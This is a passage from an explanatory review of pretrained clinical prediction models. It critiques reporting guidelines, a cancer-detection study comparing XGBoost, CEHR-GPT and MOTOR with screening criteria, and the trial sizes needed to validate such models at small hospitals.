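Both tools cover pretrained models, since they apply to regression and machine learning. But the TRIPOD+AI glossary has no entry for pretraining, and its definition of training data does not fit these models well. Under that definition, the data used to train a model should ideally represent the patients it is meant for. TabPFN was pretrained on simulated tables rather than patient data, and the 2.57 million adults and children in Stanford's pretraining data were not meant to represent patients at a hospital in Pavia. The sample size is also ambiguous. For a linear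 probe on CLMBR-T-base, it could mean the millions of patients used for pretraining, the 128 labelled examples or the thousands of patients used to choose the penalty. A paper needs to report all three numbers so that a small hospital can tell whether the result applies to it.

In February 2026, Mese and colleagues published REFINE, a more specific checklist that experts agreed on for reporting medical research with foundation models and language models, including work on images.

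Guidance does not change practice quickly. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* used PROBAST+AI to assess models for women who had diabetes during pregnancy. The studies included 75 to 3,203 women and 10 to 608 events. Only one study had determined its sample size appropriately. Another had 21 events and more than 300 candidate predictors.

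### Record-based models against cancer screening criteria

Better ranking matters to patients only if it changes who gets tested or treated. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering whether it does than most studies because it compares models with the criteria doctors use now, such as age, smoking and inherited mutations.

They used All of Us, an American research programme that combines health records with genetic data and surveys. After exclusions, the data included about 38,000 people with cancer and 210,000 without. For each cancer, they trained XGBoost on the diagnoses recorded up to 12 months before the cancer was found. They then used each model to flag as many people as each existing criterion does, and compared the two groups using lift, the cancer rate among flagged people divided by the rate in everyone. Multiplying the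 lift by the share of people flagged gives the share of all cancers in the flagged group, which is easier to interpret.

| Existing criterion | People flagged | Cancers included by the criterion | Cancers included by XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast: age 40–74 | 64% | 84% | 92% |
| Colorectal: age 45 | 64% | 89% | 88% |
| Lung: smoking history and age 50–80 | 23% | 60% | 66% |
| Liver: hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 48% | 67% |
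| Pancreas: inherited mutation | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Pancreas: family history | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Stomach: family history of stomach cancer | 1% | 7% | 4% |

The abstract reports a 3- to 6-fold higher enrichment than with traditional risk factors, but this applies only to some comparisons with mutations and family history. The gain was at most about 12% over the age and smoking criteria in the table, which are used to decide who is screened for the common cancers, and there was no gain for colorectal cancer. The result for stomach cancer is very uncertain because there were few cases.

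The pancreatic result is the most interesting, because most people have no screening for this cancer and it is usually found late. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100,000 will be diagnosed with it a year from now. The 1,000 people at highest predicted risk would include about three of the 20, while 1,000 people with a mutation would include about one. That is an improvement, but scanning the first group would still mean scanning about 997 people without the cancer.

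### Why the gain might be smaller in practice

Some of the apparent gain may come from the study's design. Two of the strongest predictors of breast cancer were "carcinoma in situ of the breast" and "acquired absence of breast", even three years before the recorded diagnosis. Women with a record of breast removal have often already had breast cancer. The model may partly have been finding patients whose first diagnosis was missing from the data, and these patients can be identified without a model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that diagnoses taken from codes need checking.

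The researchers also used the same people without cancer as the comparison group for every cancer, apparently including women in the comparison for prostate cancer. XGBoost can infer a person's sex from past diagnoses. If half the comparison group were women, a model that used only sex would have an AUROC of 0.75 for prostate cancer. The age criterion for prostate cancer also seems to have included women, and restricting the criterion to men would roughly double its lift.

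Each person with cancer entered the study exactly 12 months before diagnosis, a date nobody could have known in advance. People without cancer entered 24 months before their last recorded condition. A hospital would have to run the model on everyone on an ordinary day, when some people who will develop cancer are three months from diagnosis and others are five years away. The reported lifts may not hold under those conditions.

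Park and colleagues give no calibration results in the main text. Lift depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can be excellent even if every predicted risk is ten times too high. Such errors would matter if a doctor told someone their risk or a hospital set a risk threshold for offering a scan.

### What pretraining added

The comparison with screening criteria did not use a pretrained model. Park and colleagues tested CEHR-GPT and MOTOR separately, after pretraining each on data from about 255,000 All of Us participants and fitting linear probes. The table gives AUROCs for predictions made three years before diagnosis. In these tests, XGBoost and CEHR-GPT used diagnoses, drugs, procedures and demographics, while MOTOR also used lab results and other observations.

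| Cancer | XGBoost | CEHR-GPT | MOTOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Breast | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.901 |
| Liver | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.933 |
| Ovarian | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Lung | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Colorectal | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.878 |
| Pancreas | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
| Stomach | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.798 |

The comparison with CEHR-GPT, whose average lead over XGBoost is about 0.035, is fairer because some of MOTOR's larger lead may come from the extra data. Both models gained most for stomach and pancreatic cancer, where XGBoost did worst. XGBoost probably did poorly, at least for stomach cancer, because there were few cases. If so, the result is consistent with pretraining making up for a shortage of events. However, the gain for ovarian cancer was close to zero, and the intervals for the rarer cancers are wide (MOTOR's for stomach cancer runs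 from 0.689 to 0.902).

This still does not test the models in a hospital with few patients. Even where cases were scarce, each model had a very large comparison group, and the pretraining used records from the same programme as the test patients. Park and colleagues also did not repeat the screening-criteria comparison with MOTOR, so it is unknown how many more cancers MOTOR would include at the same number of scans.

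No one in the study had a scan because of a prediction, so it doesn't show whether flagged people would accept testing, whether doctors would find their cancers at an earlier stage, or whether they would live longer. Some would be treated for slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. Park and colleagues plan to use past records to estimate false alarms, follow-up tests and shifts in stage. These estimates would help in choosing a threshold but would not measure what happens to patients.

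### No trial where local samples are small

No published randomised trial seems to have tested a pretrained prediction model at hospitals with only a few hundred labelled patients. There also seem to be no published tests at such hospitals using silent deployment, in which a model makes predictions for current patients but doctors don't see the predictions. Regulators do not appear to have cleared any such model based on so small a sample.

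The nearest evidence comes from old records. Guo and colleagues tested models with small training samples in Toronto and Boston, and Wu and Wang studied 879 women at one clinic. Both teams compared pretrained models with simple baselines and measured calibration, but neither changed anyone's care.

A small hospital could hardly fill the gap alone. Suppose it has 200 eligible patients a month, of whom 5% die. A silent deployment would take ten months to record 100 deaths, and an AUROC of 0.75 would then have a standard error of about 0.03. The hospital could detect a model that has failed badly or whose predicted risks are far too high, but it could not choose between two good models.

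A trial that measures patient outcomes needs far more patients. It would need about 13,500 in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 5% to 4%, which would take this hospital more than five years. The realistic design is a trial across many hospitals, each adapting the same pretrained model with its own small set of labels.

The choice of comparator would matter as much as the trial's size. If the trial compared the pretrained model with usual care, a good result would show that the alerts help, but a five-predictor regression might have produced equally useful alerts. Adding a third group of patients, whose doctors received alerts from the regression, would show whether pretraining had made a difference. The trial would then need many more patients, because the difference between two sets of alerts is likely to be smaller than the difference between alerts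 and none.
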